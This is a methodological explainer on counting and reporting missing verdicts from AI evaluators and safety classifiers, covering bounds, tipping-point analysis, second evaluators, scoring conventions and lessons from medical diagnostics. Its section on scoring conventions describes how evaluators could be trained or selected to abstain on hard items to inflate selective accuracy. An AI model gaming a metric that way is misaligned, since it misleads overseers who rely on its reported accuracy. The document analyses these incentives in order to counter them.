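Choe and colleagues tested the estimator on 2,000 simulated points and two classifiers. Each classifier abstained on 80% of the points near its own decision boundary and 20% of the others. The first would have been right on 86% of all points and the second on 74%. Their accuracies on the points they answered were much closer, at 86% and 81%, because the second had abstained on many points it would have got wrong. The researchers calculated a 95% confidence interval for the true gap in accuracy over all points and repeated the test 1,000 times.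 A valid interval should miss the true gap in about 5% of runs.

| Model used for the estimates | Prediction alone | Weighting alone | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 100% | 76% | 100% |
| Random forest | 64% | 14% | 5% |
| Combination of several models | 91% | 3% | 5% |

With the combined models, the doubly robust intervals were half as wide as those from weighting. With linear models, both estimates that the doubly robust method relies on were wrong, and its interval missed the true gap every time. The intervals also became unreliable when some points had less than a 20% chance of receiving a prediction.

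Another test used 5,000 photographs and two classifiers with identical hidden predictions but different confidence thresholds. The interval for the difference between them correctly included zero, even though a fixed threshold violates positivity. Choe and colleagues attribute this to coincidence, because the two classifiers abstained on similar photographs and had similar hidden scores on them.

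### When an evaluator always refuses the same items

Bellibatlu and colleagues write that the verdicts lost to refusals on COVID-19 passages "are not missing at random". They warn against dropping refusals and treating the remaining items as representative, which is a mistake if refusals depend on content. This warning is compatible with the proof by Choe and colleagues, which allows refusals to depend on content because it compares only items with identical text.

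Both statements can therefore be true, but the proof helps little with these refusals. Rewording the question rarely changed whether Claude Sonnet refused, so many passages probably had little or no chance of a verdict, and weighting cannot recover verdicts for passages that never receive one. Grouping the passages by a coarser feature, such as subject, might restore positivity. But the analyst would then have to assume that Sonnet would have judged refused and answered passages on the same subject equally well, which the proof does not show.

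Resending each refused item several times under the same settings helps show whether its verdict can be recovered. If the evaluator sometimes returns a verdict, the operator can use it, assuming the evaluator would have judged the item the same way on the runs where it refused. If the evaluator never returns one, the operator needs bounds or outside evidence.

Choe and colleagues suggest that regulators could require vendors to reveal the hidden prediction on an agreed share of abstentions, chosen at random, so that auditors could estimate the rest without seeing the whole system. A provider could do the same for a safety filter by letting a random tenth of blocked grading requests through for approved testers. This would not help when the model itself refuses, because there is no hidden verdict to release.

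### Worst-case bounds

If nothing is known about the missing values, an analyst can still calculate the lowest and highest results they allow. With coverage c, the overall average is again cA + (1 − c)U, where A and U are the averages over answered and unanswered items. For a proportion, U must be between 0 and 1, so

cA ≤ overall average ≤ cA + (1 − c)

The interval is as wide as the share of missing values. Manski, who developed this approach for economics, stresses that a larger sample will not narrow it.

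The table gives the bounds for the harm classifier when reviewers have supplied gold labels for all 1,000 outputs. The low figures for sensitivity and false alarms assume that every missing verdict would have been "harmless", while the low figure for accuracy assumes that every missing verdict would have been wrong.

| Measure | Answered items only | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
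| Accuracy | 94.7% | 85.2% | 95.2% |
| Sensitivity | 90.0% | 54.0% | 94.0% |
| False-alarm rate | 5.0% | 4.7% | 11.3% |

The interval for sensitivity is four times as wide as the one for accuracy because 40% of harmful outputs have no verdict. It would be even wider without gold labels for the unanswered outputs, since the analyst would not know how many of them were harmful. If all 100 were harmful, sensitivity could range from 54 / 160 (34%), if the classifier would have missed them all, to 154 / 160 (96%), if it would have caught them all. Human review rules out these extremes, although it cannot reveal the missing verdicts.

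These bounds describe the 1,000 outputs in the test. For future outputs, sampling error would widen the accuracy interval to about 83–96.5%.

*AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong, 2026) gives the equivalent formula for ratings, which fills every gap with the lowest rating and then with the highest. If a judge rates 90% of texts on a scale of 1 to 5 and those ratings average 4.0, the average over all texts is between 3.7 and 4.1.

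Statisticians have long disagreed about whether such intervals are worth reporting. Manski reports that William Cochran and two colleagues suggested a similar worst-case analysis for surveys in 1954, but that Cochran later concluded the results were too wide to be useful. Manski replies that narrowing the interval requires stronger assumptions, which make the conclusion less credible. If the evidence supports only a wide interval, researchers should accept that they do not know more.

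Even wide bounds can show which judge scores lowest. Bellibatlu and colleagues calculated bounds on how often Sonnet gave the same verdict under two wordings of the COVID-19 task, which is its stability score. Of the 500 pairs, 130 (26%) include a refusal, and the published interval is 0.486 to 0.746. Sonnet's published score of 0.584 on the other pairs would imply about 0.43 to 0.69, so they must have used a different count for the ends of the interval. With either interval, Sonnet's highest possible score is below the 0.838 of the next-lowest judge on this task. Sonnet therefore has the lowest stability score whatever its missing verdicts would have been, although malformed outputs explain part of this.

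Bounds can also be enough to make a decision. Manski favours the minimax-regret rule, which picks the option that would fall least short of the best one in its worst case. Suppose an operator must either pass or block all 100 unanswered outputs, and that passing a harmful output counts as a loss of 10 and blocking a harmless one as a loss of 1. The worst-case loss is 1,000 for passing them, if all are harmful, and 100 for blocking them, if all are harmless. The rule therefore favours blocking, without any estimate of how many are harmful.

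The bounds can be narrower if a log records why each verdict is missing. *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (2016) shows this for a study of HIV in Malawi, where people's HIV status was missing for several reasons. Suppose 40 of the classifier's 100 missing verdicts came from server faults unrelated to content. The analyst could assume that the classifier would have been as accurate on those 40 as on the answered outputs, and apply the worst case only to the other 60. The bounds on accuracy would narrow from 85.2%–95.2% to 89.0%–95.0%.

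### How bad would the missing items have to be?

A tipping-point analysis starts from a conclusion and calculates what the missing items would have to be like to overturn it. For a limit L on the overall harm rate, the tipping point is the value of U at which the overall rate reaches L:

U = (L − cA) / (1 − c)

In the earlier comparison, Model 1 looked safer than Model 2, with a reported harm rate of 6.7% against 8%, but 100 of Model 1's outputs had no verdict. Its overall rate reaches 8% if U, the harmful share of those outputs, is (8% − 6%) / 10%, or 20%. The conclusion that Model 1 is safer is therefore wrong if more than 20 of the 100 are harmful. From their sample, the reviewers estimated the share at 40%, with an interval of 23% to 57%, so the conclusion is probably wrong.

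A claim that Model 1's harm rate is below 12% is more secure, because its tipping point of 60% is just above the top of the interval. A claim that the rate is no higher than 16% needs no sample, because it would hold even if every unanswered output were harmful.

The same calculation works for accuracy. If the classifier had to answer everything, it would be at least 90% accurate as long as it got at least 48 of the 100 unanswered outputs right. Guessing at random between two labels would get about 50 right, so accuracy of at least 90% is plausible. But a classifier that consistently misreads technical material could do worse than guessing, and reviewers' labels alone cannot rule that out.

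The tipping point does not depend on any estimate of what the missing items are like, so readers who disagree about the refusals can still agree on it. They then have to decide which side of it the true value is likely to be on. A threefold difference in harm between answered and refused items, as in the comparison with Model 2, is easy to believe if a filter designed to block harmful text caused the missing verdicts, but much harder to believe if server faults did.

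### Filling the gaps with a second evaluator

Sending the unanswered items to another evaluator can raise coverage considerably, since most judges refused none of the COVID-19 items that Sonnet declined. But little is documented about how often evaluators from different providers refuse the same items, so an operator should measure the second evaluator's coverage on the items the first refused rather than on the whole set.

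The second evaluator may also make the mistakes that the first would have made. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge 400 pairs of responses. Each judge picked the better response in 91% to 93% of pairs, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, where 0 would mean unrelated errors. The judges made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

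If two judges are each 92% accurate and their errors have a correlation of 0.56, the second is wrong on about 60% of the items the first gets wrong, compared with 8% if their errors were independent. So if the first judge abstains mainly on items it would have got wrong, a second judge that replaces it will do much worse on those items than its usual accuracy suggests. Safety refusals may be less of a problem, because an item can trigger a filter and still be easy to judge.

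A very different model can be less accurate. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between these frontier judges, or others like them, and five small open-weight models, but the small models were right on just 66% of pairs. On these figures, a small model would be wrong on about 45% of the items the first judge would get wrong and 33% of those it would get right. For a second frontier judge, the figures would be about 60% and 4%, respectively. The second frontier judge is therefore the better substitute unless the first judge would have got at least two thirds of the unanswered items wrong.

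Adding more evaluators helps less than their number suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to label 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether one followed from the other. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, although independent judges with the same error rates would all have been wrong on fewer than one. When n judges have an average error correlation of r, their votes contain about as much information as

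n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent votes. For these nine judges, r was 0.39 and the result was 2.2. Even when all nine agreed on a label, it was wrong about 9% of the time.

Kohli also assigned random labels to 28 unreadable outputs. This had little effect because they were fewer than 0.1% of all judgments, but it would matter if 10% of verdicts were missing. In the running example, assigning random labels to the unanswered outputs would give an expected accuracy of 90.2%, which mixes the classifier's performance with random guessing.

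### Using a second evaluator without trusting its verdicts

Chen and colleagues use a second model's output to narrow the bounds instead of accepting it as the answer. They studied conversations where some customers had left no rating, and had a language model assess the conversations. The model can be inaccurate, because the method assumes only that its output is unrelated to whether the rating is missing, among cases with the same true rating and recorded features.

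Applied to the running example, the method works as follows. Suppose a second classifier reads all 1,000 outputs. Among the 900 that the first classifier answered, the gold labels show that the second flags 70% of harmful outputs and 10% of harmless ones. It also flags 34 of the 100 unanswered outputs. If its error rates are the same on those, the harmful share U must satisfy

0.7U + 0.1(1 − U) = 0.34

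which gives U = 40%, the true figure. Accepting the second classifier's verdicts as they stand would give 34%. With only two possible answers and an informative second classifier, the method gives a single value. With more possible answers or a less informative model, it may give a range.

In tests based on real customer-service conversations, the method produced intervals about 89% narrower than the worst-case bounds. The assumption is harder to defend for two AI evaluators, because the text that makes one refuse could also mislead the other. If the second classifier caught only half of the harmful outputs among the refusals, it would flag 26 of the 100, and the same calculation would give 27% instead of 40%. Chen and colleagues let the analyst relax the assumption step by step to see how quickly the interval widens and how large a violation would overturn a conclusion.

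A small random sample of human labels removes the need for this assumption. The second classifier labels all 100 unanswered outputs, reviewers label a random 25, and the analyst corrects the classifier's total using the difference between its labels and the reviewers' on those 25. This is the doubly robust estimator with a known 25% chance of review, so it is unbiased however poor the second classifier is. Suppose the reviewers find 10 harmful outputs, and the second classifier flags seven of those and one harmless output. It has flagged two too few out of 25, or 8%, so the estimate is 34% + 8% = 42%.

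The margin of error is about 14 points, compared with 17 for the reviewers' sample alone. A more accurate second classifier would reduce it further, while a very poor one could raise it above 17. The result is still an estimate of how many unanswered outputs are harmful, and the first classifier's verdicts on them remain unknown.

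## How should missing verdicts be counted and reported?

In the running example, an analyst can truthfully report the harm classifier's accuracy as 94.7%, by leaving out the 100 outputs without a verdict, or as 85.2%, by counting them as errors. Other analysts treat a missing verdict as a third label or fill in a value for it. These conventions measure different things, and they encourage different behaviour if developers use the resulting score to choose or train evaluators.

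### What each convention measures and rewards

The table applies the conventions to the running example.

| Convention | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Question it answers | Behaviour it rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the item out | 94.7% | 90% | How often is a verdict right when there is one? | Skipping hard items |
| Count it as wrong | 85.2% | 54% | On how many items is there a correct verdict? | Guessing |
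| Fill in "harmless" | 91.2% | 54% | How well does a system work if it lets unanswered outputs through? | Refusing, if harm is rare |
| Fill in "harmful" | 89.2% | 94% | How well does a system work if it blocks unanswered outputs? | Refusing, if only sensitivity matters |
| Treat it as a third label | none | none | How often does each outcome occur? | Refusing consistently, if the score measures agreement |

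The first two incentives follow from a short calculation. If a correct verdict scores 1, a wrong verdict scores 0 and a missing verdict scores v, an evaluator raises its expected score by answering whenever its chance of being right is above v.

Counting missing verdicts as wrong sets v to 0, so any guess is better than no answer. If the classifier had labelled all 100 unanswered outputs "harmless" without reading them, its score would have risen from 85.2% to 91.2%, although 40 of those outputs are harmful.

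Leaving an item out has the same effect as giving it the evaluator's average score on the other items, so v equals the selective accuracy. The classifier's selective accuracy is 94.7%, so it could improve its score by skipping items it had a 90% chance of getting right.

An operator can avoid both incentives by fixing v in advance, according to how bad a missing verdict is compared with an error. With v at 0.8, the classifier scores (852 + 80) / 1,000, or 93.2%, and guessing would lower its expected score on any item where its chance of being right is below 80%.

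A third label is useful in a table of counts but misleading in a measure of agreement. As noted earlier, a judge that refuses everything agrees with itself perfectly. Matching refusals can also inflate agreement between two evaluators. Suppose one provider's filter blocks the same 400 of 1,000 outputs for two classifiers, which agree on 80% of the other 600. Counting the matching refusals as agreement would raise the reported figure to 88%.

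### Counting every non-answer as wrong

*JMed48k* (Xun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 12,484 questions from Japanese licensing exams for 11 health professions. The missing answers come from the evaluated models rather than from an evaluator, but the arithmetic is the same. A refusal, an unreadable answer, a failed request and a lost result all count as wrong, and accuracy has the same denominator for every model. Xun and colleagues chose this rule so that no model could raise its accuracy by declining difficult questions.

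The rule suits an exam, since a candidate gets no marks for a blank answer and Xun and colleagues compare the models with the official pass marks. They removed 93 questions for which the health ministry had published no usable answer. This does not distort the comparison, because the same questions were removed for every model, regardless of what any model did. Their treatment of failed requests is less convincing, because a server fault lowers a model's score as much as a medical mistake does.

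The choice of convention matters more in a second experiment, which measures how much the models rely on images. Xun and colleagues asked 2,579 questions twice, once with the images and once without, and subtracted the accuracy without images from the accuracy with them. Without the images, GPT-5 declined to answer 11.2% of the questions and GPT-5 mini declined 20.3%, citing the missing figure.

Xun and colleagues then asked the refused questions again and told the models to guess. GPT-5 got 25.0% right and GPT-5 mini 24.5%, a little above the 20% or so expected from random choice. The researchers used these rates to fill in the refusals. The table gives the gain from images, in percentage points, under each convention.

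| Treatment of refusals | GPT-5 | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Count as wrong | 22.9 | 23.1 |
| Leave out | 17.0 | 12.2 |
| Fill in with the accuracy of guesses | 20.1 | 18.1 |

GPT-5 mini gains slightly more from images than GPT-5 if refusals count as wrong, and clearly less under the other two conventions. Xun and colleagues call counting refusals as wrong the most conservative convention. It is conservative for accuracy, but here it produces the largest gain from images, because refusals occur only when the images are missing. Counting them as wrong lowers accuracy without images and leaves accuracy with images unchanged, which widens the gap.

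The filled-in figures are probably the best of the three, because they rest on actual attempts at the refused questions. Those are the questions where images helped most, and leaving them out hides that gain. The published figures imply that images raised GPT-5 mini's accuracy by about 41 points on the questions it had refused, compared with 12 points on the rest.

Gemma 4 31B may need the same correction. Xun and colleagues state that models other than the two from OpenAI almost never refused. But they also report that, on 121 questions whose answer options were images, Gemma left about 22% blank and wrote a short refusal for another 22% when the images were removed. They did not measure its refusals on other questions, so its reported gain of 14.7 points may be too high.

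Comparing an evaluator's accuracy under two conditions carries the same risk. If an evaluator refuses mostly in Yoruba, counting refusals as wrong will exaggerate how much worse its judgment is in Yoruba than in English, though it will correctly measure how much less often Yoruba items get a correct verdict.

### Filling in values as a check

Some tests have no right answers, so a missing answer can't count as wrong. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) gave each of 20 models 225 short scenarios, presenting every scenario 30 or 50 times. Each scenario has two defensible options, such as a more obedient and a more independent course of action, and a model's score is the share of its answers on one side.

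Of the 148,500 responses in English, 2,658 (1.8%) were unusable. Only 51 of these were explicit refusals, and most of the others were blank or unreadable. Didenko and colleagues excluded all 2,658. As a check, they repeated the analysis after replacing each unusable response with the model's most common answer to the same scenario. Their main measure, Kendall's W, which measures how closely several rankings of the models agree on a scale from 0 to 1, changed by at most 0.0051.

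This check is weaker than it looks, because it filled only 1,518 of the 2,658 gaps. The other 1,140 came from 38 cases in which a model gave no usable answer to a scenario in any of its 30 runs, so there was no most common answer to copy. The gaps the check did fill mattered least, because a model that answered a scenario in only some runs nearly always chose the same option, and adding more copies of that option could hardly change its score.

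Three models from the Russian company Yandex each have 11 of these unanswered scenarios, or 4.9% of the test, so each model's lowest and highest possible overall scores are 4.9 percentage points apart. The scores of all 20 models span 28.8 points, with an average gap of about 1.5 points between neighbours, so the missing answers could move a model several places in the middle of the ranking. The paper's main conclusion probably holds, because it concerns the models at the top and bottom. Filling the 38 cases first with one option and then with the other would have tested it properly.

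An operator who runs an evaluator several times per item and takes the majority verdict can make the same mistake. Filling gaps from the other runs works only for items that received a verdict at least once, and the operator should report separately how many items never received one.

### Missing scores that a script hides

*Safety for Whom?* (López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2026) is missing scores from evaluators. The researchers trained a model to refuse requests for political manipulation while still answering factual questions about politics. Two evaluators scored its responses. LlamaGuard-3 judged whether each response was unsafe, and WildGuard judged whether it was a refusal.

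An audit in the paper's appendix found 112 files of refusal scores missing for WildJailbreak and 109 each for HarmBench and StrongREJECT, all tests of harmful requests. The scores were missing because the researchers had not yet filled them in for every version of the model, not because WildGuard refused to produce them. The script that combines the three tests averages whichever scores it finds, so a version with a missing score is averaged over fewer tests than a version with all three.

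Scores that López-Ávila and colleagues quote for an earlier training method, ThinkSafe, show how large this effect could be. ThinkSafe's rates of unsafe responses were 9.14% on HarmBench, 0.32% on StrongREJECT and 7.35% on WildJailbreak, an average of 5.6%. The same script would report 3.8% if the HarmBench score were missing, and 0.3% if only the StrongREJECT score were available. López-Ávila and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing refusal averages only where all the required scores exist.

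A second gap, which is harder to repair, is that the evaluation script looks for the words "Response refusal: yes" in WildGuard's output and records everything else as "not a refusal", including outputs it cannot read. Counting unreadable outputs this way makes the trained model look less safe than it is on harmful requests and less overcautious than it is on harmless ones.

The distortion is probably small. The researchers logged unreadable outputs while preparing their training data and found one among about 40,000 prompts. But the responses in the evaluation were different, and the script did not log failures there, so nobody can count them now. Giving unreadable outputs a separate code would have taken almost no effort.

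### How medical researchers count inconclusive results

Medical researchers have argued about the same choices for decades. According to NEJM Clinician, researchers studying CT scans for narrowed heart arteries usually left out unreadable results or counted them all as positive or all as negative. The usual table has two rows for the scan result (positive and negative) and two columns for the patient's true condition. Schuetz and colleagues (2012) added a third row for unreadable scans and found 26 studies with enough detail to fill it in.

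They recommended the "intention to diagnose" rule described earlier, which counts every unreadable scan as an error. When Ma and colleagues applied this rule to the 26 studies instead of leaving those scans out, sensitivity fell by about 6 percentage points, and the share of healthy patients correctly cleared fell by about 11 points. The share of positive results that were correct, which matters most to a patient who has just tested positive, fell from 88.4% to 78.0%.

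Ma and colleagues object, based on simulations, that the rule understates the scan's accuracy. In one simulation, scans failed at random for 10% of patients. When failures were counted as errors, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity contained the true value in only 33% of simulated datasets, and the interval for accuracy in healthy patients never did. Leaving the failures out gave intervals that contained the true values about 93% of the time.

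Counting unreadable scans and excluding them are both reasonable, because they answer different questions. A hospital has to count them to know how many patients will leave with a correct result, but a researcher measuring how well readable scans detect disease can leave them out if they are missing at random.

Both readers can calculate the figure they need from the three-row table. The counts also help when a description is unclear. Ma and colleagues at one point describe the intention-to-diagnose rule backwards, with sick patients as false positives and healthy ones as false negatives. A reader with the counts could spot the slip immediately.

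Many studies do not report those counts. According to Ma and colleagues, Shinkins and colleagues (2013) found that published studies report inconclusive results inconsistently and inadequately. Under the 2015 version of STARD, a widely used checklist for reports on diagnostic tests, authors should explain how they handled indeterminate results and missing data, and include a table of test results against the true condition.

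The counts also need a date and a version. *The effectiveness of coronary computed tomography angiography and functional testing* (2024), a later analysis of heart scans, found that most of the inconclusive results came from 14 studies that used older scanners. It counted such results conservatively, which lowered the measured accuracy of CT scans as a whole. A hospital with a newer scanner would need separate figures, and so would an operator whose provider has changed its filter since the test.

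### Where the comparison with medicine fails

The assumption that Ma and colleagues rely on is harder to defend when verdicts are missing because of a safety filter than when scans are unreadable. The filter checks the same text as the evaluator and blocks it because its content is judged too dangerous, which is not why scans become unreadable.

Studies of diagnostic accuracy compare scans with a reference test, so researchers usually know which patients with unreadable scans were sick. But operators of AI evaluators often have no gold labels, especially for outputs that nobody has reviewed.

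A doctor normally orders another test when a scan is unreadable, but software may deliver the unchecked output to the user when an evaluator gives no verdict. A patient also has no reason to make a scan unreadable, but a user who wants harmful material may trigger the filter on purpose.

Incentives also differ, because a developer can train an evaluator to abstain on difficult items, while a hospital cannot train a scanner to fail on difficult patients. The developer can then report higher selective accuracy, and can get the same result by selecting a version that already abstains on those items. The scoring rule therefore affects which evaluators developers build as well as how they describe them.

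### A completed report

The table below is a report for the running example. Most of the figures come from earlier sections. Suppose also that the provider's filter caused all 100 missing verdicts, that another 12 requests failed because of server errors but succeeded when resent, and that 800 of the outputs were in English and 200 in Swahili. The product delivers unanswered outputs to the user.

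| Entry | Result with gold labels | What to report without them |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts | 96 flagged, 804 cleared | The same |
| Missing verdicts | 100 refusals, 0 abstentions, 0 malformed outputs | The same |
| Failed requests | 12, all answered after resending | The same |
| Overall coverage | 90% | The same |
| Coverage by topic | Biology 50%, other 100% | The same |
| Coverage by language | English 95%, Swahili 70% | The same |
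| Coverage by true class | Harmful 60%, harmless 93% | Coverage by type of prompt |
| Selective accuracy | 94.7% | An estimate from reviewed samples |
| Accuracy with missing verdicts counted as wrong | 85.2% | An estimate from reviewed samples |
| Rule for unanswered outputs | Deliver to the user | The same |
| Performance of the whole system | Sensitivity 54%, false alarms 4.7% | An estimate from reviewed samples |
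| Bounds if the classifier had answered everything | Accuracy 85.2% to 95.2%, sensitivity 54% to 94% | Share of outputs flagged, 9.6% to 19.6% |
| Harm among unanswered outputs | 40 of 100 | 10 of 25 in a random sample, so about 23% to 57% |

The report should include counts of zero, because a reader who sees only "100 refusals" cannot tell whether there were no abstentions or nobody counted them. The operator should also state the evaluator's version, the instruction it received, the date of the test, the number of retries and any filter settings.

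Separate rows for topic and language can still hide a poorly covered group. All the missing verdicts in this example concern biology. Suppose that 80 of the 200 biology outputs are in Swahili and that the classifier returned a verdict on only 20 of them. Coverage of that group is 25%, compared with 50% for biology overall and 70% for Swahili overall. If there are enough items, the report should include a table of coverage for each combination of topic and language. Kashif and colleagues' proposal to give each group its own refusal rate also applies to these combinations.

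The two accuracy figures should appear alongside coverage and the counts by true class, so that readers can apply whichever convention suits their purpose. An operator deciding whether to use this classifier in a product should look first at the whole system's performance, the only entry that reflects what happens to unanswered outputs.

If the report ranks several evaluators, the researchers should choose the main convention before they see the results. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini changed places depending on how Xun and colleagues counted refusals, so a choice made afterwards could decide the winner.

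### What to report without gold labels

More than half of the entries require only a good log, so every operator can report the outcomes, the coverage by topic and language, and the rule for unanswered outputs, even without any labelled items.

Measuring coverage by true class requires gold labels, but researchers can often use the test's design as a substitute. They usually know which prompts they wrote to be harmful, so they can compare coverage on those with coverage on the harmless ones, as Azime and colleagues did for African languages. The substitute is imperfect because an evaluated model may respond safely to a harmful prompt.

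Without labels, the bounds can show only how many outputs the classifier would have flagged, not how many of those flags would have been correct. The classifier flagged 96 of the 1,000 outputs and left 100 unanswered, so it would have flagged between 96 and 196 if it had answered everything.

A few hundred labels are enough to estimate the remaining entries. The reviewers should draw separate random samples from the flagged, cleared and unanswered outputs, and the analyst should scale up the counts from each sample to the size of its group. The table shows one possible result.

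| Group | Outputs | Reviewed | Harmful in the sample | Estimated harmful in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 96 | 48 | 27 | 54 |
| Cleared | 804 | 134 | 1 | 6 |
| No verdict | 100 | 25 | 10 | 40 |

These 207 labels give an estimate of 100 harmful outputs, of which the classifier flagged 54. The estimates match the true figures only because this example uses convenient numbers.

The cleared outputs are a large source of uncertainty. One harmful output in a sample of 134 is compatible with anywhere from 1 to about 30 harmful outputs among all 804. If there were 30, the whole system's estimated sensitivity would fall from 54% to 44%. An operator who used the entire review budget on refusals would miss this, so the sample of cleared outputs has to be large, especially when harm is rare.

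If there is no budget for review, the operator should leave the accuracy entries blank and state that nobody has measured accuracy. The operator can still report agreement with another AI evaluator, labeled as agreement, along with the number of items both evaluators answered.
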